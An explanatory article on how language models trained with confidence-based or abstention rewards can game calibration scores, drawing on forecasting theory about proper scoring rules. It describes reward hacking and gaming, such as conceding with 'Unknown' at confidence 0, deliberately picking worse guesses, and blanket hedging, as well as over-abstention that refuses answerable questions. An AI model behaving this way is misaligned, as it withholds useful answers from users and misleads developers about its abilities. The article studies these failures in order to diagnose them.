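# Strategic hedging under confidence-based rewards: how language models can game calibration and abstention scores

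## How models are rewarded for their confidence, and what gaming would mean

A language model is a program that generates text using patterns learned from a large body of human writing. Such models often state plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations, in the same assured tone as facts. One way to reduce hallucinations is to train models with rewards that depend on their stated confidence, or that give some credit for "I don't know". A possible side effect is strategic hedging, in which a model may learn to express doubt in whatever way scores best, even when this doesn't help users judge which answers to trust, or leaves answerable questions unanswered. The word "strategic" does not imply that the model has a plan, since training strengthens whatever output has earned more reward.

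### Rewards for checkable answers

Language models are trained in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word of existing text. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt with a number called the reward, and an update makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Questions with a known answer suit this method well because a program can check each attempt. The standard reward for these questions is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) set out to improve this reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*.

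That reward encourages guessing. Let p be the chance that the model's best answer is correct. Answering earns p on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing has the higher average reward whenever p is above zero, even when the question is a stranger's birthday and p is 1/365. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* explains that a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model reasoned carefully or guessed.

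Most public tests of models share the flaw. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares them to exams on which students bluff, and reports that nine of ten influential benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". A revised version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it declined to answer most of the rest. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, even though it made more than three times as many errors.

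### Scoring a stated confidence

One remedy asks the model for a number along with its answer. This stated confidence runs from 0 to 1 and gives the probability that the answer is correct. Calibration means that the numbers hold up in bulk: of all the answers a model gives at 0.7, about 70% turn out correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average those gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

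ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

An ECE of 0 is perfect.

The Brier score is the average of (c − z)² over all answers, where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, so its negative can serve as a reward. At confidence 0.9, a correct answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually holds. It is strictly proper because every other report has a worse expected score.

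Damani and colleagues combine the two parts by subtracting the Brier score from the point for correctness. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, once with the plain 0/1 reward and once with the combined reward. Accuracy hardly differed (63.0% and 62.1%), but ECE was 0.37 with the plain reward and 0.03 with the combined one.

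A model can achieve a low ECE by always stating a confidence close to its average accuracy. Measuring discrimination, or how well stated confidence separates correct from incorrect answers, can reveal this. The common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly picked correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In the HotpotQA experiment, AUROC was 0.50 under the plain reward and 0.69 under the combined one, so the improvement was more than a shift to a constant confidence, though many wrong answers still had higher confidence than correct ones. The calibration gain was smaller outside the training task. Across six other datasets, ECE averaged 0.21 under the combined reward and 0.46 under the plain one.

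### Giving credit for abstaining

The other remedy lets the model decline and makes that better than being wrong. Its simplest form is a ternary reward, with one value each for a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. Say a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses L, and abstaining earns 0. A model with probability p of being correct then expects, if it answers,

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L.

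This is above zero exactly when p is greater than the answering threshold, t = L/(1 + L). A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75, and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. With no penalty, the threshold is 0 and the model should always guess, as on an ordinary exam. The rule goes back to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on when a recognition system should reject an input. Some training methods use the same threshold for every question. For example, TruthRL (2025) uses a penalty of 1 and therefore a threshold of 0.5, as *TIAR* (2026) points out.

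A model's coverage is the share of questions it answers. A higher threshold should lower coverage and raise the accuracy of the answers that remain.

Kalai and colleagues added to this old idea by printing the rule in the question. They suggest instructing the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and stating that a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. (At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, which the preprint misprints as 2.) Some national exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar rules. The *Nature* version calls questions with a printed rule "open rubric" questions and mostly uses an equivalent wording in which a mistake earns 0 and abstaining earns t.

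The argument for stating the penalty is that some errors do more harm than others. A made-up capacity limit for an elevator is more harmful than a made-up expansion of an acronym, and a model has no information about which situation applies if the grader hides the penalty. A cautious model then scores best under some penalties, while a model that answers more readily scores best under others. Stating the penalty makes it possible, in principle, for a single model to score best at every setting by answering whenever its chance of being correct exceeds the stated threshold t. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration.

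Kalai and colleagues tried open rubrics on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026. The models declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than a program that refused every question. The models were overconfident under this rule, and overconfidence is the problem that rewarding doubt is meant to fix. Kalai and colleagues also concede that people who use these systems rarely state a threshold, which weakens the proposal.

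The two remedies are closely related. Suppose a model states its confidence and a program abstains on its behalf whenever that confidence falls below the threshold. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging the abstention reward, suitably rescaled, evenly over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives the same correctness-minus-Brier reward that Damani and colleagues use.

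### Four models and a hundred questions

A small example shows how a model can score well without being a good model. Four imaginary models face the same 100 questions. Each model's best answer has a 90% chance of being correct on each of the 50 easy questions and a 30% chance on each of the 50 hard ones. The models have the same knowledge and differ only in how they report it.

| Model | What it does | Correct, of 100 | ECE | Brier score |
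|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Answers all; states 0.9 on easy questions, 0.3 on hard ones | 60 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Blanket hedger | Answers all; states 0.6 every time | 60 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Conceder | States 0.9 on easy questions; gives an empty answer at confidence 0 on hard ones | 45 | 0 | 0.045 |
| Over-abstainer | Answers 10 easy questions at 0.9; declines the other 90 | 9 | 0 (answered only) | 0.09 (answered only) |

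On an easy question, the honest model's Brier score is 0.01 nine times in ten and 0.81 once in ten, which averages 0.09. The same calculation gives 0.21 for a hard question, and the mean of the two is 0.15.

Blanket hedging means giving nearly the same cautious confidence, or the same vague wording, to every answer, whatever the model knows. The hedger in the table is perfectly calibrated, since it states 0.6 and is right 60% of the time, but its confidence is useless to anyone deciding which answers to check. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy always yields an ECE of zero. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found a milder version of this problem in real measurements when it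 compared confidence that a model states in words with confidence inferred from agreement among its repeated answers. The two had almost the same ECE (0.036 and 0.043), but the agreement signal had more than double the resolution, a measure of how far accuracy varies between high-confidence and low-confidence answers. These pooled figures come from somewhat different sets of questions, so the exact ratio deserves less weight than the fact that the difference barely showed up in ECE.

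The conceder is harder to detect than the hedger. On hard questions it might have answered correctly, it gives a wrong or empty answer with near-zero confidence, so that the low confidence is "right". An empty answer at confidence 0 is certain to be wrong, so it receives no Brier penalty, while an honest attempt at 0.3 receives a penalty of 0.21 on average. The conceder therefore gets by far the best Brier score in the table, despite giving up 15 correct answers. It also has a high AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the honest model and 0.5 for the hedger. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, named this behaviour confidence reward hacking and found it in trained models, some of which ended up answering "Unknown" with confidence 0. As Kalai and colleagues observe, a model that took this to its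 limit could be wrong every time and have no calibration error.

A model over-abstains when it declines questions that it would answer correctly often enough to be worth answering under the stated rule. The over-abstainer makes one mistake on the whole test, compared with 40 for the honest model, and it is as accurate as any other model on the questions it answers. Only its coverage of 10% reveals the over-abstention.

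### Telling gaming from honest doubt

None of these behaviours is wrong in itself. If a model could not tell easy questions from hard ones, 0.6 would be the best confidence it could report, and the hedger's numbers would be honest. They are blanket hedging when the model can tell the questions apart but its stated confidence doesn't reflect this. Proving hedging therefore requires separate evidence of what the model can distinguish, such as the agreement among its repeated answers to the same question.

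When a model concedes, its stated confidence is accurate, because "Unknown" has no chance of matching the reference answer. But the user loses the answer the model would otherwise have given. A user who ignores warnings may be better off without an answer that is wrong 70% of the time. Even then, the honest course is for the model to abstain openly under a rule that allows it, and a developer who wanted the model's best attempt has still lost 15 correct answers.

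Whether a model abstains too much depends on the threshold. At t = 0.5, it should decline the hard half of the questions and answer the easy half. At t = 0.95, it should decline all 100. Wu and colleagues propose testing for excessive caution by checking whether the share of declined questions that the model could have answered correctly is below t, as it should be. A forced-answer check measures this share by asking the model the declined questions again without allowing it to abstain. The over-abstainer in the example would get 51 of its 90 declined questions right, or 57%, so it would fail at t = 0.5. It would pass at t = 0.75, even though it had a 90% chance of answering each of 40 declined questions correctly, because the hard questions lower the average. The check is more reliable on groups of questions of similar difficulty.

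### Reward hacking and learning failure

One possible reason a trained model would behave in any of these ways is that doing so increases its reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimizing an imperfect stand-in for what the designers want (the proxy reward) leads to poor results by the measure they care about (the true reward). *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) uses a working definition that covers any behaviour that raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one.

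The other possibility is a learning failure, in which training settles on one policy even though the model could reach another that earns more. The same behaviour can be either, depending on the reward. If the Brier score is the whole reward, conceding is reward hacking, because its penalty is 0.045 per question, against 0.15 for honesty. If the reward also includes a point for each correct answer, honesty earns 0.45 per question and conceding earns 0.405, so conceding would be a learning failure. Blanket hedging does worse than honesty under both of these rewards. Under a reward based only on ECE, hedging and honesty tie, so training would not favour either.

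Over-abstention scores lower by definition, as long as the reward used in training is the stated rule. (A developer who adds a bonus for caution may well make over-abstention worthwhile.) With a penalty of 3, the best policy in the example is to answer the easy half and decline the rest, which scores 45 − 15 = 30 points. The over-abstainer scores 6. Training can still lead to over-abstention. A model that starts by answering everything gets 60 right and 40 wrong, for a total of −60. Refusing everything would raise its score to 0, so a model that learns to be generally reluctant more easily than it learns to be selective can improve greatly by refusing more and still miss the policy that scores 30.

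Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analysed this slide mathematically. Losses on hard questions push the model towards refusal, and because the model uses the same internal machinery for all questions, it starts refusing easy ones too. As it answers less often, it receives fewer of the rewards that could reverse the trend. The usual safeguard, a penalty for straying from the original model, weakens at the same rate. Meanwhile the average reward rises towards zero, so the training curve appears to show progress. The proof covers a simplified learner, but in an experiment with the same rule, a model of 1.5 billion parameters took less than ten training steps to stop answering questions it could still solve. Wu and colleagues saw a related fault in a model they trained with thresholds stated in the prompt. It refused too often even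 at t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty and refusing cannot score higher than guessing.

Confidence numbers can get stuck for a similar reason. Wang and colleagues sampled answers from three models before reinforcement learning and found that fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5. Training can only strengthen outputs that the model produces, and they prove that the training update for each confidence value is proportional to how often the model states it. If a model almost never states 0.3, training will barely reinforce that value, even where it would earn a higher reward.

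Reward hacking calls for a different reward, but a learning failure can persist even under a flawless reward and calls for a different way of training. Wang and colleagues first teach the model to use the whole range of confidence values. Che and colleagues have the model always answer and state a confidence, then apply a threshold afterwards to decide when it abstains. Choosing between a new reward and new training requires working out what the observed behaviour earned under the exact reward in use, and comparing that with what the same model could have earned by behaving differently. A rise in refusals or a narrow band of confidences is not enough evidence to make that choice.

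## Theory of forecasters who only report a probability

A weather forecaster can announce any chance of rain but can't make it rain. Weather forecasting is therefore a good place to see what a score does to honesty, since the forecaster controls nothing except the reported number. (A language model also chooses the answer that its confidence refers to, which changes the incentives considerably.)

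### Playing the system

By 1950, meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts. That year, Brier (1950) proposed a method in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* and observed that the forecasts with the best scores may not be the most useful ones. A forecaster then has to choose between ignoring the scoring system and "hedging" or "playing the system", which means choosing forecasts for their effect on the score. The temptation to hedge is strong because it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to work out the weather.

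Hedging in this older sense means reporting something other than one's belief in order to improve a score. It includes exaggeration as well as caution, so it is broader than the blanket hedging described earlier.

Brier's remedy was to have forecasters state probabilities and to score them by squared error. His original version adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2, double the scale used here. He illustrated it with ten real forecasts, for a period in which it rained three times, and the forecaster scored 0.19. Repeating a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42, the best any constant forecast could have done, so this forecaster had some ability to tell wet periods from dry ones. Brier wrote that a forecaster who states only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself". Someone who can't tell wet periods from dry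 ones does best by repeating the usual frequency of rain.

The Bureau tried the score on experimental six-hour rain forecasts, and some of the staff objected. Brier attributed most of the criticism to misunderstanding, or to disillusionment at how rarely anyone could predict rain with much confidence.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is p and reports q. The loss is (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it stays dry, so the expected loss is

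p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), which reflects how uncertain the weather is. The other term, (q − p)², is the expected penalty for misreporting. It is zero only when q = p, so the Brier score is strictly proper. A forecaster who believes 0.8 and cautiously reports 0.6 raises the expected loss by 0.04, from 0.16 to 0.20. Exaggerating to 1.0 raises it by the same amount. Reporting 0.75 raises it by only 0.0025, so the incentive to correct small misreports is weak.

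Without the squaring, the loss would be the distance between the report and the outcome, and its expected value would be p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. This is a straight line in q, so a report of 0 or 1 always minimizes it. With a belief of 0.8, the honest report loses 0.32 on average and a report of 1.0 loses only 0.20. Training a model with this natural-looking score would therefore reward overconfidence.

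### Proper rules as convex curves

The Brier score is one of infinitely many proper scoring rules, and a single result describes them all. Leonard Savage published a version of it in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery (2005) prove a general and rigorous form in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. They believe that Winkler and Murphy coined the word "proper" in 1968, and they trace the idea back at least to Good in 1952.

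With the Brier score written as a reward, so that higher is better, an honest forecaster with belief p expects a reward of −p(1 − p). Plotted against p, this is a bowl-shaped curve that falls from 0 at p = 0 to −0.25 at p = 0.5 and returns to 0 at p = 1.

A fixed report of, for example, 0.6 earns −0.16 if it rains and −0.36 if it stays dry, so its expected reward is a straight line from −0.36 at p = 0 to −0.16 at p = 1. The line touches the bowl at p = 0.6, where the report is honest, and lies below it everywhere else. At p = 0.8 the line is at −0.20 and the bowl is at −0.16, a gap equal to the 0.04 calculated above.

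A curve that bends upwards like this one is convex, and it never falls below any of its tangent lines. Any convex curve therefore gives a proper rule. The forecaster reports a probability, the grader draws the tangent at that point, and the heights of the tangent at its two ends are the payments for "no rain" and "rain". Every proper rule also gives a convex curve, because each possible report corresponds to a straight line, an honest forecaster is always on the highest line available at their belief, and the upper edge of a collection of straight lines is convex. The rule is strictly proper if the curve has no straight parts. All reports within a straight part earn the same, so the forecaster has no reason to choose the true one.

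The reward for abstaining can be described in the same way. A model that can only answer or decline has two lines to choose from, so its curve is flat up to the answering threshold and then rises in a straight line. Its best choice reveals only which side of the threshold its belief is on. In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) call these one-kink rules V-shaped and note that all proper rules for yes-or-no events can be built from them. For example, Wu and colleagues show that averaging an abstention reward over all thresholds gives a Brier reward. Averaging many kinked curves produces a smooth one, which gives the model a reason to report its exact belief.

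### Calibration without knowledge

Calibration alone gives much weaker protection. A weather forecaster who announces the overall frequency of rain (the base rate) every day is perfectly calibrated, like the blanket hedger in the earlier example.

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who knows nothing, not even the base rate, can become calibrated on any sequence of events if the forecaster can randomise.

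A forecaster needs randomness because an opponent who controls the weather could otherwise make every forecast wrong. Suppose the opponent makes it rain exactly when the announced chance is below 50%. Every forecast is then off by at least 50 percentage points. If the forecaster instead picks at random between two numbers, the opponent has to choose rain or sun before seeing which number comes up, and this strategy no longer works.

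Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give an especially simple way of doing this. The forecaster uses a grid of probabilities, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and keeps a running gap for each:

gap = number of rainy days that followed this forecast − number there should have been.

Suppose the forecaster has used 0.4 on ten days, six of them rainy. Four rainy days would have matched the forecast, so the gap is +2. The forecaster has also used 0.5 on ten days, four of them rainy, so its gap is −1. Today the forecaster picks 0.4 with probability 1/3 and 0.5 with probability 2/3, in inverse proportion to the sizes of the gaps. If it rains, picking 0.4 widens its gap and picking 0.5 shrinks its gap, while the opposite happens if it stays dry. With these probabilities, the expected sum of squared gaps changes by the same amount whether or not it rains, apart from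 small terms. That amount is proportional to the distance between the two grid points, so a finer grid makes it smaller.

A suitable pair of neighbours always exists. The gap at a forecast of 0 can't be negative, because there can't be fewer than zero rainy days, and similarly the gap at 1 can't be positive. So either some gap is zero, and the forecaster announces that number, or the gaps switch from positive to negative between two neighbours. With a slight variation of the method, the long-run calibration error is at most half the distance between grid points.

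The forecaster never looks at the sky. Foster and Hart suggest calling the method "backcasting" rather than forecasting, since it only repairs the past record. They add that good calibration among election forecasters and prediction markets should therefore not be very surprising. They don't claim that anyone uses the method on purpose, and they point out that such forecasters are also judged by tests like the Brier score.

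Calibration is still useful because it lets people take forecasts at face value, even though it is poor evidence that the forecaster knows anything. A traveller in an unfamiliar city can use calibrated local forecasts to decide whether to unpack an umbrella, without studying how local forecasters use their numbers. Foster and Hart tell of a large online retailer whose old forecasting model was so badly calibrated that the purchasing team had learned to buy more than it suggested. When a more accurate and calibrated model replaced it, the company lost money until the team unlearned the habit.

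The Brier score is better evidence of knowledge because a forecaster can't score well without it. If rain is as unpredictable as a coin toss, no method can push the long-run score below 0.25. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, show that a knowledgeable forecaster can fix poor calibration without losing that knowledge. The forecaster replaces each intended number with the frequency of rain on earlier days when they intended that number. If it has rained on 40% of the "70%" days, the next "70%" becomes 40%. Over time, this lowers the Brier score by at least the amount that miscalibration had added.

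Honest reporting is optimal under every proper rule, but the choice of rule can still affect how forecasters compare. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that a forecaster who is calibrated by the Brier score's standard is calibrated under every bounded proper rule. It also gives an example of two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of whom does at least as well as the other by the Brier score but worse by another proper rule.

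### Passing a calibration test while withholding information

An expert who knows the true probabilities can exploit the weakness of calibration tests for personal gain. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) studies an expert who sends forecasts to a decision-maker. The decision-maker compares past forecasts with outcomes and takes new ones at face value as long as the record is calibrated.

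In their example, today's weather has an 80% chance of matching yesterday's. An honest forecaster says 80% after rain and 20% after a dry day. A vaguer forecaster says only 60% or 40%. To stay calibrated, this forecaster must say "60%" on a mix of days where two-thirds have a true chance of 80% and one-third have a true chance of 20%, because (2/3 × 0.8) + (1/3 × 0.2) = 0.6. The "40%" days have the opposite mix. Both forecasters pass the calibration test, but a third who says 100% and 0% fails it.

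Jain and Perchet prove that this pattern is general. In the long run, a calibrated expert can produce a given distribution of forecasts if and only if it is a mean-preserving contraction of the honest distribution. The expert can merge high and low forecasts into intermediate ones, as long as the average stays the same, but cannot spread them further apart. A calibration test can therefore detect exaggerated confidence but not vagueness.

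An expert who earns a commission might merge forecasts. Suppose an analyst knows each day whether an asset has an 80% or a 20% chance of beating the market, and the two kinds of day are equally common. An investor who buys gains 0.4 if the asset beats the market and loses 0.6 if it doesn't, so buying makes sense when the probability is at least 60%. The analyst earns a commission on every purchase. The analyst's best plan is to say "60%" on all of the 80% days and half of the 20% days, and "20%" on the rest.

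| Analyst's forecasts | ECE | Brier score | Days on which the investor buys | Investor's average gain per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 0.8 or 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 50% | 0.10 |
| Merged: 0.6 or 0.2 | 0 | 0.22 | 75% | 0 |
| Exaggerated: 1 or 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50% | 0.10, if the investor still trusts the forecasts |

Merging increases the analyst's commissions by half and eliminates the investor's profit without raising the ECE. Exaggerated forecasts fail the calibration test, yet this particular investor would do as well with them as with honest ones. The Brier score ranks honest forecasts first, exaggerated ones second and merged ones last.

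In general, the expert's best long-run payoff equals the value of a "persuasion problem", a standard model in economics in which a sender commits in advance to a policy for revealing information. Here the calibration test takes the place of that commitment. Jain and Perchet assume that the expert is penalized for failing the test, since otherwise the expert might prefer to fail it. They also give a more benign example, a financial platform that gains a good reputation from precise forecasts but loses user time, because people who get a clear answer leave sooner. The platform's best policy can therefore be to give coarse forecasts.

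Calibration guarantees that an investor who acts on the forecasts will do at least as well in the long run as by making the same choice every day. In the example, that choice would be never to buy, which earns 0, and the investor who trusts the merged forecasts also earns 0. The analyst can therefore meet this guarantee while withholding all the information that is valuable to the investor.

### When honesty scores worse

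An honest forecaster also passes the calibration test, but can score worse than a strategic one over a limited number of events, because outcomes can differ by chance from what the true probabilities would predict. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure as truthful if a forecaster who reports the true probability of each event gets close to the lowest achievable expected error. A measure has a truthfulness gap when honesty leads to a large error and some other strategy leads to a small one.

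One example uses blocks of three events. The first event in each block is a fair coin toss, the second never happens and the third always does. An honest forecaster says 0.5, 0 and 1. Over 300 events, which include 100 tosses, the number of heads typically differs from 50 by about 4, so the "0.5" forecasts look slightly wrong.

A strategic forecaster can remove this error. After the toss lands heads, the forecaster says "0.5" about the second event, which is certain not to happen. After tails, the forecaster says "0.5" about the third event, which is certain to happen. Every block now contributes one success and one failure to the "0.5" forecasts, so the calibration error is zero. But the forecaster has pretended to be unsure about one known outcome in every block, which doubles the average Brier score from 0.083 to 0.167.

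With T events, the honest forecaster's total error grows like √T, while the strategic forecaster's stays at zero. A hundred times as many events makes the honest total only about ten times as large, so the average error per forecast falls, from about 0.013 to 0.0013 in this example. The advantage from this trick is therefore small on a large test.

Haghtalab and colleagues prove that a similar gap exists beyond artificial sequences, for any independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. Their proof uses smooth calibration error, which avoids sharp bin edges by pooling nearby forecasts gradually. An honest forecaster's error again grows at least as fast as √T, while a strategic forecaster can limit the error to a power of log T, which grows far more slowly.

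The theoretical form of ECE gives every distinct forecast its own bin, and the gap can then be proportional to T. A forecaster whose honest beliefs are 0.501, 0.502, 0.503 and so on puts one event in each bin, and the outcome, 0 or 1, is always about 0.5 away from the forecast. Rounding every forecast to 0.5 would remove most of the error. The wide bins that researchers use for language models largely avoid this problem, but they don't prevent the three-event trick.

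Haghtalab and colleagues reduce the incentive to misreport by calculating smooth calibration error on a random subset of the events, where each event has an even chance of inclusion, and averaging over all possible subsets. A forecaster who wants to cancel an earlier error no longer knows whether that error will count. They prove that an honest forecaster's score is then within a constant factor of the best possible score. Proper scoring rules are truthful without this adjustment, but an honest forecaster of fair coin tosses still has a Brier score of 0.25, so the score alone doesn't distinguish poor forecasting from events that are hard to predict.

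Grading on random subsets of the forecasts does not make every calibration measure truthful. One exception is U-calibration, which Kleinberg and colleagues designed for forecasts whose users have unknown aims. It measures the most that the forecasts lose, under any bounded proper scoring rule, compared with the best constant forecast. Minimising it protects every user, but Qiao and Zhao (2025) show in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* that it also rewards forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty, even when the grader uses random subsets.

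Qiao and Zhao also prove that no measure can give a low error to someone who forecasts 50% for fair coins, limit the losses of every user who acts on the forecasts, and make honesty close to optimal in all cases. These goals conflict because decisions can have sharp thresholds, where a tiny change in a forecast switches a user from one action to another. If the true probabilities contain a little random noise, exact ties with a threshold become rare and the conflict mostly disappears. For that setting, Qiao and Zhao offer a measure called step calibration. For each cutoff, it sums outcome minus forecast over all forecasts at or below that cutoff, then takes the largest total, ignoring sign. When the measure is computed on a random subset of the forecasts, honest reporting is close to optimal, and the measure still limits users' losses.

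How far these results apply to a language model depends on the feedback it gets. A forecaster can cancel past errors only if it learns each outcome before making the next forecast. A model that answers test questions separately doesn't learn the earlier outcomes, so it can use neither the three-event trick nor Foster and Hart's running gaps. Repeating a base rate needs no such feedback during the test, and a model can learn the base rate from training on similar questions. Blanket hedging is therefore the more realistic worry for ordinary language-model tests.

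### Skill scores

Even a proper rule can lose its protection if someone rescales it. Forecasts for a desert and for a rainy coast are hard to compare by Brier score, because one climate is more predictable than the other. Meteorologists therefore use skill scores, which compare a forecaster with a simple reference, usually the base rate:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's average Brier score ÷ reference's average Brier score).

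A perfect forecaster has a skill score of 1 and the reference forecaster has a skill score of 0. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying scoring rule is proper.

The fault is easiest to see with a single forecast. Say it rains on 30% of days, and the forecaster believes that today's chance is 50%. The reference forecast of 0.3 loses 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it stays dry. Dividing by these numbers makes an error on a dry day count more than five times as much as an equal error on a rainy day. The expected skill is then highest at a report of

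0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 0.16.

A forecaster who believes the probability is 50% should announce about 16%, because the score is divided by a number that depends on the weather that occurs. Dividing by a fixed number would not change the best probability to announce.

In 1973 Murphy compared a skill score calculated for each forecast separately with one calculated for a whole collection, and found both improper. The individual version can encourage a lot of hedging, while the collective version generally encourages only a little, and less as the collection grows. With 100 or more forecasts the collective version is approximately strictly proper, because one day's weather barely changes the divisor. Murphy also identified standardised versions of the Brier score that are strictly proper. A developer who wants a normalised confidence score can use one of these instead of dividing each reward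 by a quantity that depends on that question's outcome.

### Contests with one winner

Ranking forecasters creates a stronger incentive to misreport. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes prediction tournaments that the mathematics department at York has run for many years on international football finals. Entrants give probabilities of a win, draw or loss for each match. A proper score gives them a reason to be honest if they want a good score, but some may care only about finishing first.

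Suppose two contestants both believe an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the one with the lower Brier score wins a prize. If both report 0.8, they tie and each has a 50% chance of the prize. If one reports 0.81 instead, that contestant wins whenever the event happens, which is 80% of the time. The exaggeration worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0001 but raises the chance of winning by 30 percentage points.

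In a larger field the incentive can reverse. Suppose ten contestants share the 80% belief and all report 1.0. They tie whatever happens, so each has a 10% chance of the prize. A contestant who switches to any lower number wins alone if the event doesn't happen, which raises their chance to 20%. Contestants gain by differing from the others in a way that might turn out to be right, so the best report depends on what everyone else is likely to say. A longer contest reduces the role of luck, but a contestant who needs to overtake several equally good rivals may still gain from making risky forecasts.

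A lottery can restore honesty. With n contestants and Brier scores between 0 and 1, the organiser gives each contestant a chance of winning equal to

(1 + average Brier score of the others − own Brier score) ÷ n.

These chances always add up to 1. Since contestants can't change each other's scores, each maximizes their own chance by minimizing their own expected Brier score, which honest reporting does. In the two-person contest, moving from 0.8 to 0.81 now reduces the chance of winning by 0.00005. But skill has little influence on who gets the prize. Two contestants with Brier scores of 0.10 and 0.20 would win with probabilities of 55% and 45%.

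## Theory of models that choose both the answer and the confidence

A language model that answers a question and then states its confidence is forecasting an outcome it partly controls. It can't make a hard question easy, but it can always give an answer that is certain to be wrong and accurately report zero confidence in it. A proper scoring rule makes honest confidence the best report for any given answer, but it doesn't ensure that giving the best answer earns the highest expected score.

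### One reward for right answers and one for wrong ones

Let f(c) be the reward for a correct answer with stated confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance p of being correct, the expected reward is

p × f(c) + (1 − p) × g(c).

Suppose the reward is one point for correctness minus k times the Brier score, so that f(c) = 1 − k(1 − c)² and g(c) = −kc². The best confidence to state is c = p, because the Brier score is proper. An honest model then expects

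p − k[p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p²] = p − kp(1 − p).

A model that concedes, for instance by writing "Unknown" at confidence 0, earns g(0) = 0 every time. On a question the model has a 30% chance of getting right, an honest attempt earns 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09 at k = 1, which is better than conceding. The same attempt earns −0.12 at k = 2 and −0.21 under the Brier score alone, so conceding is better in both cases. In general, conceding is better when p is below 1 − 1/k. This threshold is one half at k = 2, and conceding is never better when k is 1 or less.

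Another common proper rule, the log score, gives ln c for a correct answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. With a point added for correctness, an honest model's expected score is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Tan and colleagues calculate that this is negative whenever p is below about 0.648, so a model with a 60% chance of being right would do better by writing "Unknown".

| Chance of being correct | Correctness only | Correctness − Brier | Correctness − 2 × Brier | Brier only | Correctness + log score |
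|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.09 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.24 | −0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 | −0.09 | 0.57 |

Each entry is the expected reward for an honest attempt. Conceding earns 0 in every column, so a negative entry means the reward favors conceding on that question.

At k = 2, the honest reward falls from 0 at p = 0 to −0.125 at p = 0.25, then rises. A model with a 40% chance of being right is on the rising part of the curve, where a little more accuracy earns a little more reward, but it could gain 0.08 by writing "Unknown" at confidence 0. Whether training leads the model to do this may depend on whether it ever happens to give that response.

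A model can use this exploit without leaving the answer blank. Suppose its best guess at a date has a 50% chance of being correct and another guess has a 10% chance. If it reports those probabilities as its confidence, the Brier score alone gives an average reward of −0.25 for the better guess and −0.09 for the worse one, so the reward favours the worse guess. Readers would find this much harder to spot than a run of "Unknown" answers.

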